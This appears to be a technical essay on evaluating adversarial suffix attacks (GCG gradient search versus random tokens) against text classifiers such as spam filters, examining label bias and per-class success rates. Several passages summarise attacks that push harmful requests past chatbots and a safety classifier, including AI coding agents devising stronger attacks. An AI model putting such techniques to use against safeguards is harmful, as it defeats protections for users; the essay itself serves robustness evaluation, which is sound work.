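Random tokens are drawn without regard to the label, but the attack stops at the first suffix that flips the prediction. Every successful suffix has therefore pushed a spam email's scores towards "legitimate" or a legitimate email's scores towards "spam". If an evaluator saves only these suffixes, they will push the scores in opposite directions for the two classes, as GCG suffixes do.

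Looking only at successful suffixes can hide the mean shift. In the example with two margins of 3.5, the successful suffixes for the spam email move the scores towards "legitimate" by an average of 3.78, and those for the legitimate email move the scores towards "spam" by an average of 3.73. These averages differ by only 0.05, even though the bias of 0.5 makes the spam email flip 82% of the time and the legitimate email 4%.

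Adding the failed attacks back does not correct the sample. When the random attack fails, it returns the last suffix it tried, which is close to an ordinary draw. A file with one suffix per email therefore mixes extreme draws from successes with typical draws from failures, in proportions that differ between the classes.

An evaluator can estimate the mean shift by averaging the shifts from the first suffix drawn for each email, whether or not it succeeded, because the stopping rule doesn't affect the first draw. With 1,000 emails per class and a standard deviation of 1, each class's average would have a standard error of about 0.03, easily small enough to detect a shift of 0.5.

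### Why gradient search can fall short

GCG should usually beat random draws with the same compute, because it builds on earlier improvements and chooses tokens that push the classifier away from the true label. It can still miss adversarial suffixes, sometimes including ones that random draws would find.

Ten rounds is a short search. To lower a margin of 2.5 to zero in ten single-token changes, GCG must reduce it by an average of 0.25 per round, and a margin of 6 requires 0.6 per round. Researchers who attack chatbots run GCG for far longer. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) provide software for such attacks in *TROPT*, and its standard example uses 500 rounds. *Talking Nonsense* uses 1,000 rounds of 256 candidates, which is 200 times as many candidates as ten rounds of 128. Making a chatbot produce a whole phrase is probably harder than flipping one of two labels, so attacking a classifier may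 take fewer rounds. Even so, Howe and colleagues found that adversarially trained models failed more often against 30 rounds of GCG than against ten.

The gradient can also mislead the search, because it does not reliably estimate the effect of swapping a whole token. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives this as the reason GCG has to run the model on each candidate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on the same check. It replaces the true gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. The prediction need not be exact, because the method still uses the true loss to choose between candidates.

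Running the model on the candidates catches tokens that the gradient overrates, but it can't recover tokens that the gradient wrongly leaves off the shortlist, because GCG never tries them. In the earlier example, one token in 50,000 can flip the email. If that token is on the shortlist at every position, each candidate has a 1 in 256 chance of containing it, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of 1,280 candidates will contain it. If the token is missing from every shortlist, GCG can't find it, while the random attack still finds it 23% of the time.

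The starting suffix also matters. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG for feature visualisation, a search for text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside a language model. They found that the initial text strongly affected whether the search succeeded, and that parallel searches often ended with very different losses. GCG changes one token at a time, so it can stall when an improvement needs two changes together. Their own method starts from several groups of promising texts and makes half of its later changes by sampling tokens from the language model's predictions instead of using the gradient. Their task was not classification, but GCG could stall in a similar way on a classifier, and rerunning it from different initial suffixes would show whether it does.

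### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient can point the wrong way even when the attacker can take very small steps. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one cause. Despite the name, it is unrelated to class imbalance and can occur in a model trained on equal numbers of examples from each class.

An attacker can lower the margin by reducing the true label's score or by raising another label's score. The gradient of the margin has one part for each score. Imbalanced gradients occur when the two parts point in opposite directions and the larger one leads the attack away from a change that would have worked.

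Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which the input is a single number. It starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and +2. The scores below are invented to match the graph's shape.

| Input | Score for true label | Score for other label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| +2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose that near 0, moving right lowers the true label's score by 1 per unit and the other label's score by 0.4. The margin then falls by 0.6 per unit, so a gradient attack moves right to +2, where the margin is 0.8 and the classifier is still correct. An attacker who tried only to raise the other label's score would have gone left to −2, where the classifier is wrong. An attacker who tried a few random points would also have reached −2.

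To exploit this, the team built an attack that spends its early steps on one score at a time, restarts several times, and then switches to the full margin. They tested it on 17 defended image classifiers, and for six of them it lowered measured robustness by more than 2% compared with the best existing single attack. They identified label smoothing, a training method that discourages a model from being fully confident in any label, as a major cause of the gradient imbalance. Attacking a single score worked less well than attacking the margin on a network with ordinary adversarial training and little gradient imbalance.

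The evidence comes from attacks on image classifiers, which take many small steps. GCG would be less likely to keep following a misleading gradient, because it runs the filter on each candidate. But it builds its shortlist from the same combined gradient, so imbalance could keep useful tokens off the list. An evaluator could test for this by building half the shortlist from the gradient of the other label's score alone. If that changes the filter's label on many more emails, the standard attack made the filter look more robust than it is.

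### GCG's result is a lower bound

If GCG flips 60 of 100 emails, at least 60 have a ten-token suffix that flips them. The other 40 may have one too, and recent work on language models gives several reasons to expect that a better search would find more.

The position of the tokens affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to make five chatbots answer harmful requests, placing the tokens either before or after the request. On Qwen2.5-7B, tokens optimised for the beginning succeeded on 60% of requests and tokens optimised for the end on 45%. On Mistral-7B, tokens optimised for the end did better, succeeding on 94% of requests compared with 71% for the beginning. On Vicuna, the success rate of tokens optimised for the beginning rose from 83% to 99% when the researchers also tried them at the end. Part of that rise could come from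 having a second attempt, but an attacker can also try twice. A filter tested only with suffixes may be weaker against tokens at the top of an email.

Other search algorithms also do better than GCG. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 of them on chatbots, giving each the same computing budget, and found that some rarely used ones outperformed the current defaults. They point out that earlier papers had tested their algorithms under different conditions, which made claims of improvement hard to compare.

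*Claudini* (2026) reports a larger gain on a model that acts as a classifier. The researchers gave AI coding agents a library of 33 existing attacks and had them write and test new ones. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attacks were tested on 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, with 30 tokens added to each. The strongest existing method, a descendant of GCG, got 48% of the requests past the model, and the best new algorithm got 80% past it. All these attacks tried to change the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the results don't show how easily an attacker could make the model reject harmless messages.

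Counting the emails that either attack flips gives a better lower bound on how many are vulnerable. If GCG flips 60 of the 100 emails and random tokens flip five of the remaining 40, at least 65 are vulnerable. If none of the 1,280 random draws flips an email, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 0.23% for that email. Even then, more than 10^44 of the 10^47 possible suffixes could still flip it.

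## When label bias lets a random attack catch up with a gradient attack

Random tokens sometimes flip an email that GCG misses, but matching GCG across a whole test set is much harder. Label bias could bring the two attacks' pooled rates together in four steps:

1. Label bias lowers the shift that an attack needs to flip an email in the disfavoured class, and raises it by the same amount for the other class.
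2. The random attack gains a great deal from a lower requirement, because it relies on rare draws, and even a small reduction makes them many times more common.
3. A gradient attack gains less, because it could already produce most of the shifts it needed.
4. Label bias therefore narrows the gap between the pooled rates, and can reverse it.

This is a derivation, not an experimental finding, and each step can fail.

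### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a spam filter gives every email a margin of 4, and the test set contains equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails. A random suffix shifts the scores by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 1,280 draws per email, the formula for repeated tries gives the random attack a success rate of 4.0% in each class.

Now suppose the filter has a label bias of 1 towards "legitimate", perhaps because most of its training emails were legitimate. Spam margins fall to 3 and legitimate margins rise to 5.

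A gradient attack's success depends on the largest shift its search finds for each email. Suppose these shifts follow a bell curve with an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1 for a weak gradient attack. For a strong one, the average is 6.

| Attack | Either class, no label bias | Spam, with label bias | Legitimate, with label bias | Pooled, with label bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 4.0% | 82.3% | 0.04% | 41% |
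| Weak gradient attack | 21% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 31% |
| Strong gradient attack | 97.7% | 99.9% | 84.1% | 92% |

Without label bias, the weak gradient attack flips five times as many emails as random tokens do. With label bias, random tokens beat the weak attack by 10 points. The strong gradient attack still beats random tokens, but its lead shrinks from 94 points to 51.

If the standard deviation stays at 1, this amount of label bias lets random tokens overtake gradient attacks whose average largest shift is between about 2.25 and 3.63. Random tokens were already ahead below that range without the bias, and gradient attacks stay ahead above it.

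The weak gradient attack gains less from label bias than random tokens do because its results vary more between emails. The explanation in step 3 doesn't apply, since the weak attack's average largest shift of 3.2 is slightly below the 3.3 typical of 1,280 random draws. For half of all emails, the best random draw produces a shift between 3.07 and 3.51, so nearly all emails become vulnerable at about the same margin. Label bias moves the spam margins from just above that range to just below it. The middle half of the weak attack's results runs from 2.5 to 3.9, so the same change in margin affects fewer emails.

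### What a reversal requires

A constant label bias changes the required shift equally for both attacks. If the gradient attack flips more emails than random tokens at every possible margin, it leads in both classes, and no constant bias can put it behind. With equal classes, a reversal therefore needs all of these conditions:

- The gradient attack leads when there is no label bias.
- Random tokens beat the gradient attack on emails with smaller margins. In the example they flip 82% of emails with a margin of 3, against 58% for the weak gradient attack.
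- The label bias is large enough to bring one class down to such margins. For the weak attack in the example, random tokens do better at margins below about 3.3, so this takes a bias of more than about 0.7.
- The random attack's lead in the disfavoured class is larger than its deficit in the other class. In the example, the lead is about 24 points and the deficit is less than 4. The lead outweighs the deficit once the bias exceeds about 0.8.

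Label bias moves half of the emails to margins where random tokens do better, but the second condition means that it doesn't create the gradient attack's weakness. An unbiased filter with a margin of 3 on every email would show the same weakness in both classes. If the test set has unequal classes, the lead and the deficit in the last condition also carry different weights.

Label bias makes one class harder to attack and the other easier, so by itself it can't raise the random attack's pooled success rate much above 50%. The ceiling in the example is 52%, which is all of the spam plus the 4% of legitimate emails that random tokens could flip without label bias. Label bias alone therefore can't put the random attack ahead of a gradient attack whose pooled rate is above that ceiling.

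*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports that on the spam task, 12 rounds of GCG succeeded more than half of the time against all but one of the undefended models. If the two classes are about the same size, a constant label bias alone would give random tokens a success rate of only about 50%, so it would be unlikely to put them ahead of GCG on most of these models. After five rounds of adversarial training, GCG succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, a rate low enough that label bias could put random tokens ahead.

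The team also chose a different attack strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. This makes differences between models visible, but it also keeps the gradient attack's success rate low enough that random tokens could overtake it. With more rounds, the success rates approached 100%.

The gap can also narrow because a random attack already brings accuracy close to zero. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) looks for a single word sequence, or trigger, that causes errors on many texts. One of its tasks, SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Picking the best of 256 random candidates reduced accuracy to 0% on entailment examples and 3.45% on neutral ones. Gradient-based attacks that chose from the same number of candidates did significantly better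 overall, but could barely improve on those two figures. The experiment doesn't show whether label bias made these classes so easy to attack.

A high success rate for random tokens is weak evidence of label bias. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that sampling random tokens "actually works surprisingly well for some models". Those models could have label bias or small margins in both classes.

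Label bias can also lower the random attack's success rate. If every margin in the example is 3 before the bias, instead of 4, random tokens flip 82% of emails without label bias and 52% with it. This is because the class that the bias makes easier to flip was already easy, while the other class becomes hard. The weak gradient attack's success rate falls only from 58% to 55%, so label bias puts the gradient attack ahead. Step 4 holds only when the random attack starts with a low success rate.

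### Label bias and mean shift

Step 1 treats the bias as a constant that affects both attacks equally, like the bias term in Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian model.

Adding a constant to the margin does not change its gradient, so GCG ranks the tokens in the same order and, given the same random choices, finds the same suffixes. Evaluators can therefore test the effect of label bias without repeating the attacks. They run both attacks to the end of their budgets, even after a success, and record the largest shift in the margin for each email. They then add the bias to the margins of one class, subtract it from those of the other, and recount the flips.

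The random tokens may instead cause the bias by shifting the mean score. Suppose the filter has no label bias and a margin of 4 on every email, but random tokens raise the score for "legitimate" relative to "spam" by 1 on average. The random attack still flips 82% of spam and almost no legitimate email. If GCG's suffixes lack this shift, the weak gradient attack flips 21% of both classes, as it did without bias. If they keep a third of the shift, because GCG leaves about a third of its starting tokens in place, the gradient attack's pooled rate is 22%. Either way, the random attack's pooled rate is now about 20 points higher, instead of 10.

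With a mean shift, random tokens can overtake a gradient attack that beats them when both have the same label bias. Suppose the gradient attack's largest shifts average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If both attacks have a constant label bias of 1, the gradient attack's pooled rate is 46%, against 41% for random tokens. If only the random tokens have the bias, the gradient attack flips 8% of emails, while the random attack still flips 41%.

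Real data give some reason to expect biases that depend on the type of suffix. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) describes an attack that misspells words so that the classifier maps them to the "unknown" token. In the Enron emails, 70% of "unknown" tokens occur in spam, and the attack was better at making legitimate email look like spam than at making spam look legitimate. A suffix of correctly spelled words would not have had this advantage.

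*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) finds a similar dependence in language models that classify a text after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The researchers gave a model random words and recorded which label it preferred. On one task, its preference for the label "hate" changed sharply, to 0.95, when they took the words from the task's own texts instead of from general English. Tokens from GCG's shortlists and uniform draws could likewise lead to different predictions, even when both are meaningless.

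Adversarial training is a less direct test. Howe and colleagues trained models on random-token attacks and then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models benefited less. The team suspects that small models only had to learn to handle unexpected suffixes. If so, random and GCG suffixes have some of the same effect on small models. But in an earlier experiment by the team, only the larger models became more robust to GCG after this training.

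An evaluator can measure how far the two attacks share a bias by comparing the mean shift of the first random draws with half the difference between the classes' average shifts under GCG. GCG must run to its full length on every email, because stopping at the first success would make the final shift depend on the email's margin.

### Shifts that do not follow a bell curve

Step 2 depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Under a bell curve, a shift of more than 3 standard deviations is 43 times as common as one of more than 4. In distributions with heavier tails, large shifts are more common and their frequency falls more slowly with size.

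One example is the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a shift larger than *x* is

½ e^(−1.41*x*),

so lowering the requirement by 1 makes success in a single draw only about four times as likely. To give the random attack the same initial success rate of 4%, the margin must be about 6.8. A label bias of 1 then raises the rate to 15% in the disfavoured class and lowers it to 1% in the other. The pooled rate doubles from 4% to 8%, whereas under the bell curve it rose tenfold.

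If the margin stays at 4, the heavier tails make random tokens much more dangerous. The tokens flip 89% of emails without label bias and 71% with it, so a random attack could rival a gradient attack even without label bias.

Real shifts may not follow any smooth curve if a few tokens have effects as strong as that of "breast" in the cancer reports.

Evaluators can check the tails because the random attack produces plenty of data. They could make all 1,280 draws on each of 200 emails, without stopping at a success, and measure each shift from that email's own average in units of its own standard deviation. A bell curve predicts that about 350 of the 256,000 shifts will exceed 3 and about 8 will exceed 4. A Laplace distribution predicts about 1,840 and 450. Counts near the Laplace predictions would mean that label bias helps the random attack much less than the constructed example suggests.

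### Emails with different margins

In the example, every email in a class has the same margin, which exaggerates the effect of label bias. Real margins vary between emails, but all 1,280 draws on one email have to overcome the same margin. If that margin is very high, every draw can fail, no matter how often the attack succeeds on easier emails.

Suppose the margins vary between emails with a standard deviation of 1, while the class averages stay the same. These are the approximate results.

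| Attack | Pooled, no label bias | Spam, with label bias | Legitimate, with label bias | Pooled, with label bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 25% | 61% | 5% | 33% |
| Weak gradient attack | 29% | 56% | 10% | 33% |

Label bias now makes the random and gradient attacks tie instead of reversing their ranking. Many emails already had margins within the random attack's reach before the bias, so shifting the average margin brings fewer new emails within reach. The gradient attack's results change less because they already varied widely.

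Variation between emails also limits what a larger budget can do. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) analyses repeated attacks on chatbots. It assumes that each request has its own chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests on which every try has failed is roughly

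[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. If α is 0.5, ten times as many tries reduce the remaining failures by a factor of only 3.2. By contrast, if every email had the same margin of 3, as the spam does in the constructed example, 18% would survive 1,280 draws and practically none would survive 12,800.

Howe and colleagues fit curves of a similar form to their results, in which the log odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of the compute spent on the attack. These curves imply that the failure rate, once small, falls as a power of compute. A mixture of easy and hard texts would produce this pattern, but it would not appear if the attack had the same chance of success on every text.

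The simplest check is to plot each class's margins before the attack. An evaluator can then use each email's margin to estimate its chance of flipping, and average these chances.

Estimating the chance of success per draw from attack logs takes more care because the random attack stops at the first success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses this issue using two datasets. The first contains 10,000 attempts at every problem, while in the second, sampling stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Two methods of estimating how success grows with the number of attempts disagreed more on the second dataset, and the researchers suspect the stopping rule caused this. They suggest a statistical correction, but an evaluator who controls the attack can avoid the issue by making the same number of draws on every email.

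### How much of GCG's reach comes from gradients

Gradients give an attacker a large advantage over random noise if the classifier is linear. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives an example with images. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value causes an error 1% of the time, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original image, and a gradient attack can go straight to it. The noise typically moves the image by 5.54, more than 20 times as far, but almost all of that movement is in directions that don't affect the prediction.

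GCG has to choose whole tokens, so it cannot move straight along the gradient. It picks the tokens at random from a shortlist. If the shortlist is no better than a random selection from the vocabulary, GCG becomes a random search that keeps the best candidate from each round.

Cardoso and colleagues found signs of this in their work on feature visualisation. The replacements that improved GCG's result were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, so a token's rank barely predicted whether it would help. When they drew tokens from the language model's predictions instead, the highest-ranked group contained more than its share of the improvements, so the gradient was noisy but still carried some information.

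Even with a useless gradient, a search that keeps improvements can shift a filter's score much more than one that starts over on each try. Suppose the filter adds up a score for each token, these scores are normally distributed over a 50,000-token vocabulary, and the shift from a random ten-token suffix has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three ways to build a suffix.

| Method | Typical shift |
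|---|---|
| Draw 1,280 complete suffixes and keep the best | 3.3 |
| Try 128 random tokens at each position in turn and keep the best at each | 8.2 |
| Fill every position with an average token from an accurate 256-token shortlist | 9.1 |

The first two methods run the filter the same number of times without using gradients, but the second gets more than twice as far because it keeps a good token in one position while searching the next. Against such a filter, noisy gradients alone would not make GCG as weak as the weak attack in the constructed example.

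In a language model, however, a token's effect depends on the tokens around it. A token that helps in one suffix may do nothing once its neighbours change, which reduces the benefit of keeping it. A reversal would be most plausible when these interactions are strong, the gradient ranks tokens poorly and GCG runs for only a few rounds.

Comparing GCG with complete redraws cannot separate these causes, because GCG uses gradients and also keeps earlier improvements, while redraws do neither. A third attack that keeps improvements without using gradients would help. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) uses a baseline of this kind for attacks that replace or insert words. It tries one random token at a time and keeps the token only if it moves the classifier closer to an error. Ben-Tov and Sharif's software includes random search and gradient-free variants alongside GCG.

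For a closer comparison, an evaluator can change GCG to draw replacements from the whole vocabulary instead of the gradient-based shortlist, keeping the starting suffixes and number of candidates the same. If this version flips as many emails as ordinary GCG, the gradients add little. If it beats complete redraws on emails at every margin, then keeping improvements is enough to prevent constant label bias from putting complete redraws ahead of GCG, even when the gradients are poor.

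## What experiments on text classifiers show for each class

In 2018, researchers at the University of Virginia tried to fool a spam filter by misspelling words in the Enron emails, a dataset in which one token is strongly associated with one label. Misspelling randomly chosen words caused more errors than misspelling words chosen by gradient. Few experiments on text report results separately for each class, and the main ones were not designed to test the effect of class imbalance.

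### Misspelled words in a spam filter

The attack, DeepWordBug, comes from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It first scores each word by how much it matters to the prediction. One scoring method replaces the word with "unknown", the token a word-level classifier uses for anything outside its dictionary, and measures how much the output changes. Another runs the classifier on only the text from that word onward, then on only the text after it, and compares the outputs. The attack then misspells the highest-scoring words by one or two letters. A person can still read "thuosands", but the classifier treats it as an unknown word.

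The researchers compared this with two baselines that misspell words in the same way but choose them differently. One picks words at random, and the other picks those with the largest gradients. Unlike the random-token attack, the random baseline does not keep redrawing until it succeeds. Every attack could make up to 30 edits per text.

The attacks were run on eight datasets with a word-level network and a character-level network. The table gives accuracy for the three datasets with two labels.

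| Dataset | Network | No attack | Random choice | Choice by gradient | Best DeepWordBug scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | word-level | 96.4% | 67.8% | 76.7% | 25.8% |
| Enron spam | character-level | 95.6% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 75.4% |
| Amazon reviews | word-level | 95.5% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 36.2% |
| Amazon reviews | character-level | 95.2% | 93.4% | 84.3% | 46.4% |
| Yelp reviews | word-level | 95.9% | 95.4% | 88.4% | 34.5% |
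| Yelp reviews | character-level | 95.3% | 91.2% | 84.8% | 42.8% |

Choosing by gradient did more damage than choosing at random in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and network, all except the word-level network on Enron. Assuming no misspelling corrected an earlier mistake, the attack success rate there was about 30% for random choice and 20% for choice by gradient. On the other seven datasets, random misspellings succeeded against the word-level network 0.6% to 10.5% of the time. The Enron emails are the longest texts, averaging 190 words, so 30 edits changed only about 16% of an average email.

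The "unknown" token probably explains why random misspellings worked so well on Enron, since 70% of its occurrences are in spam. If spam and legitimate emails contained the same total number of words, "unknown" would be 2.3 times as common in spam. A simple filter that adds up the evidence from each word would then shift towards "spam" by log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, for every unknown word, and by 25 for thirty. The network in the experiment is not additive, so its shift could be much smaller, but it is likely to be in the same direction.

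This association makes legitimate email easier to attack than spam. Misspelling "meeting" in a legitimate email removes evidence that the email is legitimate and adds evidence that it is spam. Misspelling "mortgage" in a spam email is less effective because the misspelling is itself evidence of spam, which partly replaces the evidence removed.

The character-level network provides a rough check on this explanation because it has no "unknown" token. The attack on it replaced characters with spaces, which the researchers found to be less biased towards spam. On this network, random edits were much less effective than edits chosen by gradient. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

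The association can't explain the reversal by itself. Both baselines turn words into "unknown", so both push emails towards "spam". Random choice could only do better if the gradient baseline picked worse words. That is plausible, because it used only the size of the gradient, which doesn't show whether replacing a word with "unknown" would help or hurt the attack. It could also have picked words that were already unknown to the filter, where a misspelling changes nothing. The researchers' explanation is that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance.

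The paper doesn't give separate rates for spam and legitimate email, which would show how much the association contributed. If half of the test emails were legitimate and all the new errors fell on them, accuracy on legitimate email would have dropped by 57 points under random choice and 39 points under choice by gradient. The researchers conclude that DeepWordBug works better on legitimate email, but they infer this from the 70% figure. The two Enron examples they print show the opposite pattern, since the classifier's label flipped after two misspellings in the spam email and fourteen in the legitimate one.

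DeepWordBug must also have made the filter misclassify a good deal of spam. Its best scoring method reduced accuracy on Enron to 25.8%. If half of the emails were spam, the filter caught at most 52% of the spam, and it caught that much only if it misclassified every legitimate email.

The paper does report one result by class. Against the word-level network, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy on "negative" texts to 20%, while accuracy on "positive" texts was still 60%. The paper doesn't name the dataset, and these figures don't identify it. If the classes were equal in size, the pooled accuracy would be 40%, but the same scoring method left 36% on Amazon, 46% on Yelp and 48% on Enron. The experiment doesn't show what caused the gap between the classes, though the association between "unknown" and spam could not be the cause if the texts were reviews.

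Some of the paper's other figures may be unreliable. It reports that choosing words by gradient reduced the word-level network's accuracy by 16% on average. One entry in that average, for the AG's News dataset, lists a fall from 90.5% to 48.5% as a decrease of 10%, but the decrease is 46%. If the accuracies are right, the average decrease is 21%. Texts in AG's News have about 41 words, so 30 edits could misspell nearly three quarters of the words in a text. Yet random misspellings reduced accuracy on that dataset only from 90.5% to 89.3%, which is surprisingly little.

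### Random and gradient-chosen triggers

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* reports results by class for both random and gradient attacks. Each attack searches for one trigger per class and puts it in front of every text in that class. The random attack tries 256 sequences of words and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on a development set. The researchers then measure its effect on separate test texts.

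Because this attack uses one trigger for a whole class, it succeeds by finding words that shift the scores of many texts in the same direction, rather than a sequence that happens to work on a particular text.

The two tasks were classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). This table gives the results for five-word triggers. The gradient attack is a search method that other researchers published in 2019. The success rates are again based on the assumption that no trigger corrected an earlier mistake.

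| Class | Accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy, random words | Accuracy, gradient | Success, random words | Success, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST positive | 89.0% | 47.2% | 10.7% | 47% | 88% |
| SST negative | 82.6% | 23.9% | 5.3% | 71% | 94% |
| SNLI entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SNLI neutral | 86.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 96% | 100% |
| SNLI contradiction | 79.8% | 53.4% | 13.4% | 33% | 83% |

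With equal class sizes, the pooled success rates on SNLI would be 78% for random words and 95% for the gradient attack. This 17-point gap doesn't match the gap in any of the three classes. The gradient attack has no advantage on entailment examples, a small one on neutral examples and a 50-point advantage on contradictions.

Some of the apparent errors on SNLI may be correct answers. The attacker puts the trigger in front of the second sentence of a pair, and the classifier judges whether that sentence follows from the first. Suppose the first sentence describes a man playing a guitar in a park, and the second is "A man is outdoors". If the attacker adds "the man drowned in hospital and died in" to the front of the second sentence, it no longer follows from the first. A classifier that stops predicting "entailment" is arguably responding correctly to the change in meaning. Adding words to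 a contradiction usually leaves it a contradiction. Even a perfect classifier might therefore appear weak on entailment and strong on contradiction.

The sentiment task has less of this problem because the researchers excluded a list of sentiment words from the triggers. The gradient attack still found words that lean toward the opposite sentiment. Its trigger for positive sentences was "drown soggy mixes soggy timeout", and the one for negative sentences included "captures" and "stamina".

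On SST, random words flipped 71% of negative sentences and 47% of positive ones, while the gradient attack flipped 94% and 88%. A bias towards the "positive" label would produce a large gap between the classes under the random attack and a small one under a strong gradient attack. The higher accuracy on positive sentences without a trigger is also consistent with this bias.

But another experiment by the researchers is evidence against a constant label bias. They drew 256 fluent phrases from a text generator, again without gradients, and kept the most damaging one for each class. These are the success rates for both kinds of random trigger on SST.

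| Trigger length | Random words, positive | Random words, negative | Fluent phrases, positive | Fluent phrases, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 45% | 60% | 39% | 19% |
| 5 words | 47% | 71% | 44% | 47% |
| 8 words | 53% | 76% | 51% | 52% |

Fluent three-word phrases flipped twice as large a share of the positive sentences as of the negative ones, and longer phrases flipped about the same share of each. These results don't fit a constant bias towards "positive", which should make negative sentences easier to flip whether the trigger is random words or a fluent phrase. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the type of text the attacker adds. This could happen if random words shifted the average score towards "positive" and fluent phrases didn't. However, each figure comes from the best of only 256 draws, so luck could account for part of the difference.

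Accuracy without an attack was also a poor guide to which class was weaker under attack. The researchers optimised triggers against one classifier and tested them on another, built on the language model BERT. Without a trigger, BERT classified 92.9% of positive and 91.2% of negative sentences correctly. The triggers lowered its accuracy by 14% on positive sentences and 51% on negative ones. Triggers optimised against BERT lowered the original classifier's accuracy by 41% on positive sentences and 25% on negative ones.

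The comparison between random and gradient triggers matched only the number of candidates. Both methods chose from 256, but the researchers' own gradient attack also improved each candidate over 1,000 gradient steps, which made the triggers more effective. On negative sentences, accuracy fell to 23% with an average eight-word trigger from this attack, but only to 40% with the best of the 256 unimproved phrases from the same generator.

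### Six tasks and no rates by class

In the most extensive comparison here of random tokens with GCG, Howe and colleagues (2025) report only pooled rates. They trained classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, on six two-label tasks. The Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. All the Pythia models learned from the same data in the same way, so differences between them should come mainly from size.

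The undefended models' robustness improved only weakly and unevenly with size. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, the speaker says that the attack success rate on spam fell from about 90% to 10%, but only over a three-orders-of-magnitude increase in model size. In the 2024 version of the paper, the team found that starting from a different pretraining checkpoint or random seed could change robustness as much as a tenfold change in size. Some of that variation might come from models that lean towards different labels, since each classification head starts from random values, but nobody can check this from pooled rates.

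Neither version gives the proportions of the two classes. The 2025 version lists 31,716 training emails, of which the team removed 2,426 for being empty or too long. If the classes had been equal and every removed email had come from one of them, the split would have become 46:54. Filtering alone would therefore have created little imbalance, but the original split is unknown.

Overall accuracy can't substitute for per-class results. In the 2024 version, nine of the ten Pythia models classified at least 98.5% of spam-task emails correctly, and the tenth, with 2.6 billion parameters, is listed at 90%. That figure could be a misprint for 99%. The model could also have mislabeled a fifth of one class and none of the other, in which case a random attack would probably succeed much more often on one class than on the other.

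### Unequal budgets

The two attacks test the same number of texts when GCG runs for ten rounds, as it did on spam. On three of the six tasks, GCG ran for only two rounds, while the random attack kept its full budget.

| Task | Question | GCG rounds | GCG candidates | Random suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is the email spam? | 10 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| IMDB | Is the film review positive? | 10 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
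| PasswordMatch | Do two passwords match? | 10 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 2 | 256 | 1,280 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 2 | 256 | 1,280 |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 2 | 256 | 1,280 |

On the last three tasks, the random attack can therefore evaluate five times as many texts as the other attack. Based on the team's estimates of the compute needed for forward and backward passes, it also uses about 4.9 times as much compute if both attacks run to the end.

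Two rounds of GCG can change at most two of the ten tokens, so at least eight keep their arbitrary starting values. In the additive filter from the previous section, two rounds with accurate gradients would typically shift the score by about 3.1 standard deviations, slightly less than the shift of about 3.3 from the best of 1,280 random suffixes. Ten rounds would shift it by about 11 standard deviations.

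These shifts are calculated for an idealised filter, but they show how much the budget matters. On WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, random tokens might match GCG even if the classifier had perfect gradients and no label bias, so a close result on those tasks would be poor evidence of a problem with either. On the three tasks with equal budgets, a close result would be much harder to attribute to the budget.

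### Which label might an odd suffix favour?

Random tokens might still favour one label on several of these tasks for reasons unrelated to class sizes. One of the example spam emails that Howe and colleagues print advertises a gift card and ends with the string "qprkelmv". If many other spam emails end like this, a filter could learn the link between gibberish and spam described earlier.

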